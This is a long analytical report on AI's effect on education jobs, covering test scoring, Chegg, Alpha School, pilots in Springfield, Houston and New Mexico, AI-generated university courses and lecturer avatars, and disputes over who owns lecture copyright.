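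The student–teacher ratio helps to separate the causes of job cuts. If a district loses 13 percent of its students and 13 percent of its teachers, the ratio stays the same and falling enrolment is enough to explain the cut. If it loses the teachers but keeps the students, the ratio rises and the cut has another cause, which could be AI or a smaller budget. Attributing the cut to AI would require evidence that software took over work those teachers did, and ideally that similar districts with equally tight budgets but no software cut fewer posts.

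Employment in college teaching fell by about 6.5 percent between 2019 and 2024, according to slides from the Chicago Fed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can't have caused the decline in the first three years, and the pandemic also occurred during this period.

Job cuts can also result from AI and budget pressure together. A college short of money might keep its tutoring centre open if it had no software to offer students instead.

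### Markers, writers and tutors

The evidence that AI caused a particular job cut may be, from strongest to weakest, an employer's statement, a worker's allegation, or timing alone. The employer's statement is strongest because the employer made the decision, though a company with falling sales may prefer talking about AI to discussing its own mistakes.

Marking is the clearest case of machines replacing people. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the Texas Education Agency would let a computer score most written answers in state tests. The system was not a chatbot, and people would still check about a quarter of its scores. The agency had used about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, which would save $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency presented the change as a way to spend less on human scoring, so the cause of the cuts isn't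 in dispute.

There is weaker evidence for a smaller cut at one essay-marking operation, which went from 45–60 people during training periods to 8–12. AI now scores most of the essays, and people handle the ones it can't. The figures come from AI Productivity's *Educators Say AI Is Hollowing Out Their Jobs From Both Ends*, which summarises the education report from *AI Killed My Job*, journalist Brian Merchant's collection of workers' own accounts of what AI has done to their work. The employer is unnamed, but the account is plausible because Texas made a proportionally similar cut.

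Merchant's report also includes Lauren Krouse, a tutor at a community college that introduced Khanmigo even though staff worried it would reduce their work. The college then cut her hours, and she eventually quit. Krouse links the cut to Khanmigo, but the college could have had other reasons, such as a smaller budget or fewer students asking for help.

Students had probably not simply switched to the software. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer quotes a Khan Academy spokesperson as saying that "students were not seeking out Khanmigo's help as much as we had hoped". If that was also true at Krouse's college, the AI tutor may have taken her place in the budget but done little of the tutoring she used to do.

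Duolingo, the language-learning company, has been more open than most about the role of AI in its cuts. In January 2024 it ended its work with about 10 percent of its contractors, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that AI was part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff in a memo that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Many of these contractors wrote and translated exercises. They didn't teach anyone directly, but the exercises in a language app take the place of much of a teacher's work.

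Other education companies have replaced people in similar ways. One contractor told Merchant that she lost a six-month contract after her company adopted AI tools that produced error-prone, plagiarised content. *How AI Replaced Me* (Rowlands, 2026) introduces an essay by Stephanie Uchino-Beach, a former primary teacher whose education technology company laid her off after it became "AI-first". She looked after the schools that bought its products, so she lost a technology company job rather than a teaching post.

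### When students leave by themselves

Chegg, an American homework-help company, lost customers before it cut staff. Students used to pay for its library of worked answers and for experts who answered new questions, but then free chatbots began to provide both kinds of answers. Chegg warned in 2023 that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, and its shares fell by 48 percent.

Chegg cut 22 percent of its staff in May 2025. In October it cut another 388 jobs, about 45 percent of its remaining staff. Lutz (2025), in *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*, reports that Chegg blamed the "new realities of AI" and a sharp fall in visitors from Google. These causes overlap, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links that used to bring students to Chegg. Chegg had tried to compete with its own AI tutor, CheggMate, trained on its library of answers.

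These cuts fell on company staff. The experts who answered students' questions were mostly freelancers in India, and Forbes put their number at more than 70,000 in 2021. The October figure can't include them, because if 388 posts were 45 percent of the workforce, Chegg had only about 860 employees. Experts paid by the answer earn less as soon as students ask fewer questions, and layoff announcements don't record that loss. The amount of work they lost is therefore unknown, but they very likely lost some in the collapse in demand that led to so many layoffs.

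Thousands of students each chose a free alternative to Chegg's experts. No school or university decided to replace the experts, and a union contract or a law requiring human teachers would have made no difference.

People paid to write students' essays have also lost work to AI. Harding, in *Thousands Of Africans Doing Homework For American Students Lose Jobs To AI*, retells a New York Times report on Kenyans who wrote essays for cheating students abroad. At its peak the business employed an estimated 40,000 people in Nairobi, and one writer started on $7 for three hours' work. Private tutors may face a similar risk, because some of their customers also mainly want help finishing tonight's homework.

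| Case | Work lost | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Texas test scoring, 2024 | About 4,000 temporary scorers | Employer named automated scoring |
| Duolingo, 2024 | About 10% of contractors | Employer named AI as part of the reason |
| Chegg staff, 2025 | 22% in May, 388 posts in October | Employer named AI and lost Google traffic |
| Essay-marking operation | From 45–60 people to 8–12 | Workers' account |
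| Community-college tutor | Hours, then she quit | Worker's allegation |
| Education content contractor | A six-month contract | Worker's allegation |
| Chegg's freelance experts | Unknown | Timing only |

The table includes no licensed schoolteachers or professors, although professors have the highest exposure scores in education. This is partly because markers and contractors are easy to drop, and customers of homework services can leave at any time. Some losses are also easier to see. A publicly traded company has to tell its investors about a large layoff, while a university can give a part-time lecturer fewer courses without telling anyone why.

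## Schools where software instructs and adults supervise

A few schools now leave academic teaching to software and employ adults to supervise. The best known belong to Alpha School, a US private chain. Public schools in Texas and Massachusetts have started testing its program. Reports about these schools describe no layoffs caused by the software, so a more useful question is whether each teaching post disappeared, changed or stayed.

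### The working day at Alpha

MacKenzie Price co-founded Alpha in 2014, after her eldest daughter grew bored at a public school. The school started with one campus in Austin, Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026), in a joint investigation with ProPublica, reports that the software billionaire Joe Liemandt put $1 billion into the school and its platform about four years ago.

Students spend about two hours each morning on software that teaches the core subjects, adapts to their answers and gives feedback. In the afternoon they attend workshops on topics such as coding, entrepreneurship and public speaking. They have no homework, according to Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education*.

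Scientific American reports that students who miss their targets work for longer than the two hours. In the forum thread *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, trinsic2 quotes an Alpha parent's review, which says that most children start on the software between 9 and 9:30 and do academic work until noon or 12:30. This is only one family's account, but it would mean that the software fills about half of an ordinary school day.

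The adults in Alpha's classrooms are guides, who motivate and coach students, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*. The article reports that Alpha hires them instead of licensed teachers and pays them at least $100,000 a year.

Alpha still employs people to work on the teaching itself, but outside the classroom. Its learning scientists, including Carl Hendrick, work with developers to train the AI models, much as specialists in Mexico write television lessons in a studio. Every campus uses these models, so Alpha can open another school without hiring another mathematics teacher.

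The number of students per guide probably varies a lot. Unbound Academy, the online charter school that Alpha's leaders opened in Arizona, planned one guide for every 33 students. Alpha's New York City campus had 22 students before this school year, so its guides can't have had large groups.

### Fewer teachers, high fees

Axios puts Alpha's tuition at $45,000 to $75,000 a year. One high school in New York charges $150,000 and promises to refund it if a student hasn't made $1 million from a business by graduation. At the lowest of these prices, three students' tuition exceeds a guide's minimum pay.

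Alpha is therefore poor evidence that schools save money by replacing teachers. If the 600-pupil school in the earlier example paid its guides $100,000 and kept groups of 25, its staff would cost $160 more per pupil than if teachers took every lesson. But Alpha shows that some parents will pay a great deal for a school without subject teachers. A cheaper competitor could offer the same software with larger groups and lower-paid guides.

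Alpha planned to grow from about a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year. Its Chicago campus opened on September 8 for pre-kindergarten through eighth grade, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Alpha Chicago opens as city's first AI, teacher-free school* (2026). Price told Axios that Alpha had announced some of the new campuses earlier and then delayed them, largely because of building problems.

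These schools are still too small to affect teaching jobs nationally. If all 50 campuses had the 160 students that Alpha expects in New York City this year, they would enrol 8,000. American public schools employ more than three million teachers, or about 520 for every 8,000 students.

Public money could change that. Texas has a new voucher programme that pays private-school fees for selected students. Alpha has roughly quadrupled the number of its Texas schools in a year, to more than 30, including virtual ones. The state has accepted most of them into the programme. Officials checked that each school operated in Texas, was accredited, had been open at least two years and gave annual standardized tests. They did not have to consider whether software or a person taught the lessons.

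Alpha has had much less success with charter schools, which need approval from education officials. By spring 2026 it had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica checked six states' records and found that officials in all six worried about what would happen to teachers' role. A Utah official feared that the adults would act more like "a life coach".

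### Alpha's test scores

Alpha says its students score in the top 1 to 2 percent nationally on MAP, a widely used set of reading and mathematics tests, and claims that they learn twice as fast as others. It also reports that its graduating class had a median score of 1530 out of 1600 on the SAT, a college entrance exam, according to Fox News' *Melania Trump urges parents to prepare children for AI in classroom*.

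The main objection is that Alpha's families are unusual. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American that the results may reflect "who's attending the school". Parents who can pay $45,000 a year can often pay for tutors too, and their children were probably doing well before they arrived. Measuring how much students improve, as Alpha does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because children with more help at home may also improve faster. A fairer test would compare students admitted by lottery with applicants who missed out. Alpha hasn't released the underlying data, so outsiders can't make even a rougher comparison.

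State tests at two schools with less selective intakes give a very different picture:

| School and test | What Alpha's leaders predicted or claimed | State result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona charter school, English | 65% proficient | 28% |
| Arizona charter school, mathematics | 60% proficient | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory School, state exams | 50–60% passing | 21% |

Texas Preparatory, an existing charter school in Austin, partnered with Alpha to use its platform. The share of its students who passed rose from 19 to 21 percent, but the share working at grade level fell from 10 percent to zero.

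These results show that Alpha's leaders were badly wrong about how well less privileged students would do, which is what a public school considering the software most needs to know. They don't prove that the software taught badly, because neither school had a comparison group. Texas Preparatory already had low scores and had failed financial audits, and during the partnership the state decided to close it. The Arizona figures are preliminary and cover the first year of an online school, a type that has long had weak results in mathematics.

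Alpha's leaders also cite their campus in Brownsville, a mostly Latino city in one of the poorest parts of Texas. One told state officials that mastery there had risen from 30 to 80 percent across grade levels. Jennifer Steele, an education professor at American University, found that Alpha's published report showed that increase only for second-graders.

### Faulty lessons

In 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained internal Alpha documents and interviewed former employees. Its article *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports that Alpha's AI produced faulty lesson plans, which company documents described as sometimes doing "more harm than good", and that Alpha copied material from other online courses without permission to train its AI. The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, found illogical multiple-choice questions in the lessons, according to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty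 lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026).

Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology and its handling of students' privacy, but its statement didn't address any particular lesson. Anna Davlantes, a spokesperson, told Scientific American that Hendrick's team spends its days "poking holes in everything" to improve the program. A company that looks for faults will have documents describing them, so the documents alone don't show how many bad lessons reached students.

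Instructional software contains mistakes, as textbooks do. A mathematics teacher can usually spot a question with no right answer and tell the class to skip it. A guide hired to motivate students may not be able to, and a student may conclude that she has misunderstood. Having someone in the room who knows the subject therefore matters most when the software is wrong. A school with no subject teachers depends on people elsewhere to find errors before students encounter them.

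### One classroom in Springfield

WBUR reported on August 20, 2026, that Kiley Prep, a public middle school in Springfield, Massachusetts, planned to try Alpha's model with about 25 of its roughly 300 students. Students at the school score well below the state average. Matt Brunell, co-director of the partnership that oversees Kiley Prep and several other Springfield schools, told WBUR that they needed "something pretty dramatic" after the pandemic. *I wouldn't call that "innovation"* (2026), a post on the education blog Whos of Who-cester, quotes the WBUR article at length.

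The pilot involves one sixth-grade class, and a veteran teacher stays with the class. The teachers' union, the Springfield Education Association, still sent a request to stop the pilot. WAMC's *Springfield Public Schools adopts AI-powered attendance software* attributes this partly to concerns about screen time, data safety and possible harm to students and teachers.

A pilot this small threatens little paid work. If the software took over two of the six daily periods and the school employed no teacher to supervise them, the pilot's 25 students would need 0.4 fewer teaching posts. Extending the program to all 300 students would remove 4.8 posts, which helps to explain why a union would object to a pilot in one classroom. The union can negotiate more easily over a pilot than over a program that the whole school already uses.

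The school's handling of the decision also caused trouble. The union's president had to file a public records request to get emails about the plan. Parents were due to hear about it on a Friday, with school starting the following Monday. Whos of Who-cester points out that Springfield had recently moved to bring these schools back under its school committee as "innovation schools", whose plans need the support of two-thirds of the educators in the building before they go to the committee. The blogger had seen no report of such a vote and wasn't sure which rules applied.

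CPTV reported that the pilot would start at the end of September and that some educators thought the decision had come too quickly. By October 6, Heinonen (2026) had called the debate "an outright controversy" in *SEZP, union debate AI in Springfield classrooms*.

### Strong students in Houston

Alpha's software reached Texas public schools with help from the state. In summer 2025 the State Board of Education voted 10 to 3 to reject Alpha's charter application. Three months later the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, was discussing using the program in public schools, according to his emails (Churchill, 2026, *Texas' Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*). State officials and people linked to Alpha approached at least ten districts, and at least three started pilots.

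All three districts use the program as a supplement. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Education Agency Helped Alpha School Pitch Its AI Tool* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that Aldine chose about 300 middle-school students who need help in mathematics, and that Fort Davis offers the program to struggling students up to eighth grade. Houston, the state's largest district, chose students with strong test scores and pays Alpha nothing for the pilot.

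The Houston pilot is at two elementary schools, Clemente Martinez and Gregg. Students who score above 60 percent in reading and mathematics spend part of the morning on Alpha's TimeBack program and then rejoin their classmates, according to Axios Houston. Their teachers remain the teachers of record, officially responsible for their progress. During that time, the teacher has a smaller class, or one with fewer students who are ready to move on.

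Houston wants to find out whether the program can speed up learning. That will be hard unless the district compares these students with equally strong students who don't use the program, because children who already score well may make good progress anyway. Even an excellent result wouldn't show how the software affects children who are behind. The pilots in Aldine and Springfield are more useful for that, though a class of 25 is too small to detect anything but a large effect.

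School closures have also given teachers at the two Houston schools reason to worry about their jobs. The district's managers voted to close 12 schools because of falling enrolment and ageing buildings. Superintendent Mike Miles said that Gregg and Clemente Martinez would have closed too if he hadn't converted them into schools focused on AI, Government Technology reports. They are among nine "Future 2" schools, which add seminars on working with AI to the district's existing curriculum. The district plans to convert up to 100 schools by July 2031.

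The conversions can move teachers to other schools even when no software takes over their lessons. AM 1070 The Answer's *Houston ISD to launch AI 'Future 2' schools in 2026-2027 school year* reported that Future 2 schools would probably have new principals and teachers. According to Government Technology, Miles wrote that four of the schools would not replace their entire staff, but the pilot schools don't accept teachers with the second-lowest rating in the district's evaluation system. If a principal recommends keeping such a teacher, the district finds them a place at another school. A teacher moved this way could easily blame AI, although the cause was a staffing rule attached to an AI-themed reform.

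### A reading avatar in New Mexico

New Mexico went further than Texas by making a program compulsory. Since the 2025–26 school year, it has required public schools to use Amira, an avatar that listens to children read aloud, from kindergarten to second grade. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) reports that the requirement covered reading tests, dyslexia screening and weekly tutoring. The contract costs about $2.7 million a year, according to Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. That would pay for about 30 teachers statewide at $90,000 each.

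Amira probably replaced other software more than it replaced teaching. The state adopted it after its maker bought Istation, whose testing program schools had used until then (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). The weekly tutoring could have reduced work for assistants who listen to children read, but none of the reports describes a school cutting their hours.

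The fight over Amira has mostly been about recordings of children's voices. Parents wanted to know where the company stored them and whether it used them to train its products. Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, told lawmakers that the company would never sell student data or use New Mexico recordings to build products for anyone else. The state then let districts apply to use another test. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reports that 18 of the state's 89 school districts and 100 charter schools had applied by September 1, 2026. Albuquerque, the largest district, kept the program but cut back on recording, according to KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026).

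Some work returned to teachers because of these privacy complaints. Los Alamos decided to use DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person. Las Cruces ended Amira's tutoring and told parents that teachers would continue to monitor children's progress. Santa Fe's fallback was i-Ready, another computer program, so giving up Amira doesn't necessarily mean more work for people.

The evidence that Amira teaches well is thin. Albuquerque's first- and second-graders had their best reading scores since at least 2021 in the year they used it, with 34 and 39 percent proficient, but the district had no comparison group. In Utah, an outside evaluation found that at-risk pupils who used Amira did better than similar pupils who didn't, but only 249 of 8,036 pupils met the recommended usage.

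Wendy Graham, a history teacher in Las Cruces, watched her daughter use Amira at home. When the girl stumbled over the word "usually", the program prompted her to repeat and define it. She already knew what it meant and had only misread the letters. A teacher who knew her would probably have noticed this, but one mistake is weak evidence of how often the program misjudges children.

The state's education department argues that Amira's assessment isn't a chatbot and makes no decisions about teaching. In November the department was proposing wider rules on student data, but they would permit some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*). Neither this argument nor the proposed rules address how many adults a school employs.

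### The strike in Bacup

In the dispute at The Valley Leadership Academy, a secondary school in Bacup, north-west England, the pupils' "virtual teacher" was a mathematics teacher working from home in Devon, about 300 miles away. No AI taught them, but the dispute shows what happens to the job of the adult in the room when the instruction comes from a screen.

Star Academies, the trust that runs the school, introduced the remote lessons in September 2025 for the top mathematics sets in Years 9 to 11 (ages about 13 to 16). Pupils worked with the teacher live, using touch screens and electronic pens. The lessons made up about 5 percent of their timetable, according to Schools Week's *Trust has 'no plans' for widespread virtual teacher rollout after backlash*. The remote teacher was a full-time employee who also took part in parents' evenings and department meetings, and the advertised salary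 included a £3,000 allowance.

A second adult stayed with the class. Rayo's *Bacup school staff strike over 'virtual' maths teacher* reports that Star's general model allowed this adult to be a qualified teacher or an apprentice, but that Star agreed to provide a qualified teacher in Bacup. The National Education Union (NEU) complained that the second adult did not lead the teaching and that Star had not guaranteed a qualified teacher for every lesson.

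The trust blamed a national shortage of specialist mathematics teachers. It had tried remote teaching in six classes at two other schools and, by its own assessment, seen better attendance, behaviour and attainment there. According to Central Radio's *Union boss on school picket line over use of 'virtual maths teacher'*, the trust said the Bacup arrangement was temporary, until it could fill a vacancy, and cost more than ordinary teaching. The higher cost is plausible, since the trust was paying two adults to teach one class, one of them with an extra allowance.

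The union wanted Star to remove the remote teacher and guarantee a qualified teacher in the room. Its general secretary, Daniel Kebede, argued that teaching depends on a relationship that "cannot happen through a screen", and called the scheme "thin-end-of-the-wedge stuff". His worry about what could follow was reasonable, even if the trust was right about the cost. The same arrangement would be cheaper with an apprentice in the room instead of a teacher, as Star allowed elsewhere. One remote specialist could also teach classes in several schools.

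WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, reported that NEU members voted to strike by 82 percent on a 75 percent turnout. It also reported that the union had 15 members at the school, about half of the teaching staff, which means roughly nine people voted in favour. They walked out on December 3, 10 and 11, and parents and pupils joined a picket line of about 40 people. The school stayed open. *Staff to strike over school's virtual maths teacher* (Chantler-Hicks) lists three more strike days planned for January 6 to 8. It is unclear whether those went ahead or whether the two sides reached an agreement.

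The qualified teacher in the Bacup classroom still had a job, but a remote teacher in Devon did the explaining. Anonymous teachers who signed the union's petition feared for the status of their work, and one thought paying the remote teacher more would affect everyone else's pay. Replacing the remote teacher with an AI tutor would eliminate the job in Devon but change the work of the teacher in Bacup very little.

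### What happened to the teaching posts

| Case | Who or what gives the lesson | Adult with the students | Teaching post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's private schools | Software | Guide | Disappeared: Alpha never created subject-teaching posts |
| Springfield | Software for core subjects | Veteran teacher | Stayed, but with different duties |
| Houston | Software for part of the morning | Usual teacher remains responsible | Stayed |
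| New Mexico | Teacher, with some tutoring by Amira | Teacher | Stayed |
| Bacup | Remote human teacher | Qualified teacher | Vacancy covered remotely, and the job in the room changed |

Alpha is the only one of these employers without subject teachers. It could plan each new school that way from the start, so it had no existing staff to dismiss or persuade to become guides. The public schools already had teachers, and all of these schools kept an adult who was qualified to teach. Local politics, contracts and licensing rules make that hard to change quickly, and a pilot is a particularly bad time to try, because a school may need its teachers back if the software fails.

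A public school could still end up with staffing like Alpha's through attrition. For instance, if the Springfield teacher retired some years after a successful pilot, the school could ask an assistant to supervise the class instead of hiring another teacher.

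## AI-made courses and lecturer avatars in universities

Most university lecturers work on contracts that expire, so universities seldom have to wait for them to retire before replacing them. According to the AAUP, 68.2 percent of faculty were contingent in fall 2023, a category that ranges from full-time lecturers on renewable contracts to people who teach one evening course. A university can often hand part of these teachers' work to AI between one term and the next.

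### Splitting up a lecturer's job

AI lets a university unbundle a lecturer's whole job at once, from planning the course to helping students who get stuck.

Suppose ten part-time lecturers each teach one section of the same introductory course and spend 180 hours on it. The university keeps one of them to check the AI's drafts and act as instructor of record. People check a quarter of the software's marking, as in the Texas state tests. The hours are invented:

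| Part of the job | Hours with ten lecturers | Hours after unbundling | Who does it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the course | 500 | 100 | One lecturer, checking AI drafts |
| Lecturing | 450 | 0 | Recording or avatar |
| Marking | 500 | 125 | Software, with hourly-paid markers |
| Helping students | 350 | 350 | Hourly-paid assistants |
| Answering for the grades | Included above | 50 | The same lecturer |
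| Total | 1,800 | 625 | |

At the average of $4,093 per course, the ten lecturers cost $40,930, or about $22.70 an hour. If the remaining lecturer keeps that rate and the markers and assistants earn $15 an hour, the new version costs about $10,500, plus software. Lower hourly pay accounts for only about $3,700 of the saving. The rest comes from fewer hours, mostly because all ten groups share one set of materials and lectures.

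A university could have made much of that saving with ordinary video. AI also does the marking and makes the course cheaper to produce. Replacing only the lectures, as in the Russian engineering trial, would save much less, only a quarter of the hours in this case.

The example assumes that students need no more help than before, but they may need more if no lecturer is there to see that many of them are confused. Even if the hours of help doubled, the course would cost only about 39 percent as much as it did with ten lecturers.

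Well-funded universities are trying some of these tools too. Lee, Shah and Wang (2025) reported in the Harvard Crimson that staff at Harvard Business School use AI to advise students and evaluate their work. The dean, Srikant Datar, said the AI gives students very quick feedback on spreadsheets.

### Why nobody sees a layoff

In the example, nine lecturers lose their course, but the university dismisses none of them. Their contracts expire as scheduled, and the department then lists one large section instead of ten small ones. There is usually no layoff announcement or severance pay, and a lecturer may learn that she has lost the course only when the next timetable appears without her name.

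The loss may not show up in headcounts either. To find it, someone would have to compare timetables from year to year and check how many sections each course had, how many students were in them and who taught them.

Lecturers may also get little warning. *From the Editor*, in the AAUP's magazine *Academe*, criticizes universities for often leaving faculty senates and unions out of important technology decisions. Part-time lecturers have even less say where they can't vote for a senate.

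### The coding module at Staffordshire

In autumn 2024, 41 students at the University of Staffordshire in England took a coding module as part of a government-funded apprenticeship, hoping to become software engineers or cybersecurity specialists. Slashdot's *'We Could've Asked ChatGPT'*, which quotes a Guardian report, describes a term of AI-generated slides, some with an AI voiceover. Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated* reports that students became suspicious because of inconsistent language, odd file names and a voiceover that abruptly changed accent.

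In October, a student named James confronted the lecturer in a recorded session, pointing out that the university would expel students who handed in AI-generated work. The comparison is a little unfair, because an essay is supposed to show what a student can do, while a slide only has to teach. But some students thought the slides failed to do even that. Gizchina's *Some UK universities are using "AI teachers" to deliver lessons* reports that one student estimated that perhaps 5 percent of the content was useful. A lecturer admitted to preparing one tutorial at the last minute with ChatGPT.

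When a student representative complained, the university replied that teachers were free to use different tools. It also defended the course's academic standards to the Guardian. The course leader promised that people would teach the entire final class. The following year, the university was apparently still using AI-made materials. It also posted a policy statement on the course website with a framework for academics "leveraging AI automation".

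A human lecturer ran the sessions and had to face the complaints, so Futurism's *Clown College* overstates the case when it says that a large language model rather than a professor did most of the teaching. AI took over much of the slide writing and some of the talking. None of these reports says that the university dropped a lecturer or paid one for fewer hours.

The Staffordshire case involved poor teaching with AI and no recorded job loss, but it shows how one could follow. Once the slides and voiceover exist, a university can ask someone less qualified to run the sessions for lower pay. The students' anger makes that riskier for the university, though they had little power to change the course while taking it.

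Using AI to prepare teaching is not unusual. Slashdot cites a survey by Jisc, a British education technology organisation, in which nearly a quarter of 3,287 university teaching staff used AI tools in their teaching. Many of them probably check what the AI writes, and their students may never notice the AI use.

### How a lecturer becomes an avatar

The voice at Staffordshire didn't belong to any of the lecturers. To make an avatar of a real lecturer, a company records her face and voice and trains software to reproduce both.

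An avatar that answers questions needs more material. In a common design, staff collect the lecturer's transcripts, slides and notes and divide them into short passages. When a student asks a question, the program finds the passages that seem most relevant and passes them to a language model, with instructions about how she explains things. The model writes an answer, and the synthetic voice reads it out. The lecturer doesn't have to take part in these conversations. If the university already has years of her recorded lectures, it may be technically able to build the avatar without her.

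An early trial at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was much simpler. In 2024, Taipei Times carried a report by the news agency AFP on a course for 30 postgraduates in which AI-generated lecturers taught some of the lessons. Pan Hui, the professor in charge, fed his slides into a program that produced the talks, and students watched on a screen or through virtual-reality headsets. In one lesson, a synthetic Albert Einstein explained game theory. The avatars couldn't answer questions, and Hui still taught part of the course in person. He said they relieved lecturers of the "more tedious" work.

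Hui tried avatars of different genders and ethnic backgrounds and found that "young, beautiful ladies" were the most popular. Students were divided over Japanese cartoon characters, and some didn't trust what the characters said. These preferences are awkward for real lecturers, who can't change their appearance to suit students. And if a lecturer refuses to let a university copy her likeness, the university may just use an invented face instead.

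Cecilia Chan of the University of Hong Kong surveyed more than 400 students in 2023 and found that they preferred human teachers to avatars. Most of them probably had little experience with avatars by then, so their views may have changed.

In April 2026, Arizona State University began testing Atomic, a platform that cuts recorded lectures into very short clips and uses AI to build lessons around them. 404 Media's *University Professors Disturbed to Find Their Lectures Chopped Up* reported that some lecturers were upset to see their work used this way. According to Information for Practice's *A university is scraping course materials for its new AI platform* (2026), subscribers pay $5 a month, and many professors discovered that the platform was using their words and faces without their knowledge.

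The National Education Policy Center's *Code Acts in Education* argues that platforms like Atomic turn staff's past teaching into an asset for the university. A lecturer on a per-course contract is paid once for a lecture, but the university can keep earning money from the recording after her contract ends.

### Harvard's $699 bootcamp

Harvard Business School asked its lecturers before making AI versions of them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep*, describes an eight-week online course where people starting companies practise investor pitches, sales calls and board meetings with AI versions of seven professors and senior lecturers. The course also includes live sessions with experts and a chance to pitch for $100,000, but it carries no academic credit.

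The seven instructors took part voluntarily. Harvard built their avatars from interviews and recordings made for the purpose, and the instructors helped test them and continue to give feedback. One of the instructors, Shikhar Ghosh, said that his avatar was not meant to replace him, and that practice with it leaves more time in live sessions for questions that need human judgement.

Osmonbekov doesn't report whether Harvard paid the instructors for this, or whether they can withdraw their avatars if they leave. By August 2026, 760 founders had taken part. If they all paid full price, their fees came to about $531,000, which could be shared with the instructors.

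A part-time lecturer whose contract is up for renewal can't refuse such a request as easily as senior staff at Harvard can, even if the form she signs describes her participation as voluntary.

David Joyner, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made an avatar of himself called "DAI-vid" for an online course about generative AI. He told Osmonbekov that if a university builds an avatar from existing material without working closely with the person, nobody can know whether it represents that person's views. This is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because a student might act on bad advice, believing that a well-known professor gave it.

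Other universities are experimenting too. ISPR's *Harvard among universities using AI clones of professors* (2026) mentions avatars in a space tourism class at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and trials at five universities with money from the US National Science Foundation.

### Who owns a lecture

A lecturer has different rights over her course materials than over her likeness. Notes, slides and recordings are mainly governed by copyright law, which in the United States tends to favour the employer. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, work that employees produce as part of their jobs is "work made for hire" and belongs to the employer from the start. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia University, says this includes professors' course materials, according to Times Higher Education's *Copyright shift may lead to AI classes, Wisconsin scholars fear* (2024).

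In *Hays v. Sony* (1988), a US federal appeals court suggested that an older exception for teachers' writings might have survived the 1976 Copyright Act, but it didn't have to decide the question, so the law may not be entirely clear. In practice, most professors rely on university policies that let them keep their copyright. British law also gives employers the copyright in work that employees do as part of their jobs, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

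Universities often treat specially commissioned courses differently from ordinary teaching. Northeastern University counts recorded lectures as "pedagogical works", separate from works it requests under a written agreement. In 2019 Purdue University adopted a rule that let it keep and manage commissioned online courses, and professors worried that it would claim their lectures too. Purdue then promised not to reuse or sell such material without the author's written consent, according to Times Higher Education. A lecturer who accepts a fee to design an AI-assisted course would therefore benefit from checking whether the university counts it as a commission.

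A university could replace a lecturer even if she fully owned the copyright in her course materials. Loughborough University's *Copyright Uncovered* (2025) explains that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. A university that can't use her slides on the French Revolution can therefore have a language model write new ones on the same topics. Copyright protects her best when the course is good because of her particular examples, exercises and explanations.

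Some rules deal with AI directly. Vanderbilt University's *Technology and Literary and Artistic Works* prohibits uploading staff's lectures, quizzes or other course materials to generative AI, or using them to train it, without the staff member's approval. The rule appears in the student handbook, so it's unclear how far it would restrain the university itself.

Separate laws cover a lecturer's face and voice. Many US states let people control the commercial use of their likeness, but the rules vary, and an employment contract can include consent to that use. Owning a recording of a lecture doesn't automatically give a university the right to create video of the lecturer saying new things. Some faculty unions now bargain over the use of members' likenesses for this reason.

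Martin Ebner and Sandra Schön of Graz University of Technology in Austria, who have made avatars of themselves, want educators to have the right to approve or withdraw the use of their avatars. In an article for the European University Association, they ask whether an avatar could go on teaching after the lecturer leaves, retires or dies. They also want universities to tell students when they are dealing with an avatar, and to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

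### The copyright dispute in Wisconsin

The Universities of Wisconsin, a public system with 25 campuses, has long let professors own what they produce in ordinary teaching and research. In autumn 2024 it proposed a policy under which the system would initially own the copyright in lecture notes, recordings and syllabuses, then transfer it to the author. It would keep a licence to use syllabuses for its "business needs and mission".

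More than ten faculty union leaders signed an open letter against the change. An anonymous commenter at the La Crosse campus warned that a university could fire someone and keep teaching her courses forever without paying her. Others feared that the system would sell the materials on its course website to train AI models.

The system's lawyers replied that US copyright law has no exception for teachers, so without such a policy the system would keep the copyright. A spokesperson said nothing would change for faculty, and the new policy would also transfer copyright to academic staff and students, whom the old one didn't cover. Academic staff in Wisconsin include many lecturers without tenure, who might have gained from the change.

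Professors had other reasons to distrust the administration. In August 2024 the system's board had voted to lay off more than 30 tenured professors and 60 other employees at the Milwaukee campus, which had a $16.4 million deficit. PROFS (2024), a group that represents faculty at the Madison campus, demanded that the system transfer copyright to any faculty member who asked for it. It also wanted the system to get permission before using or selling materials for purposes their author hadn't intended.

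The system then set up a working group of faculty representatives, senior administrators and lawyers, whose discussions included AI. Their revised draft, described in the Universities of Wisconsin's *February University Policy Distribution*, still makes the system the default owner. But copyright in scholarly works would pass to the author automatically, with some conditions and exceptions, which is better than having to ask for it. The exceptions matter a lot because the summary doesn't include the general promise to seek permission that PROFS wanted.

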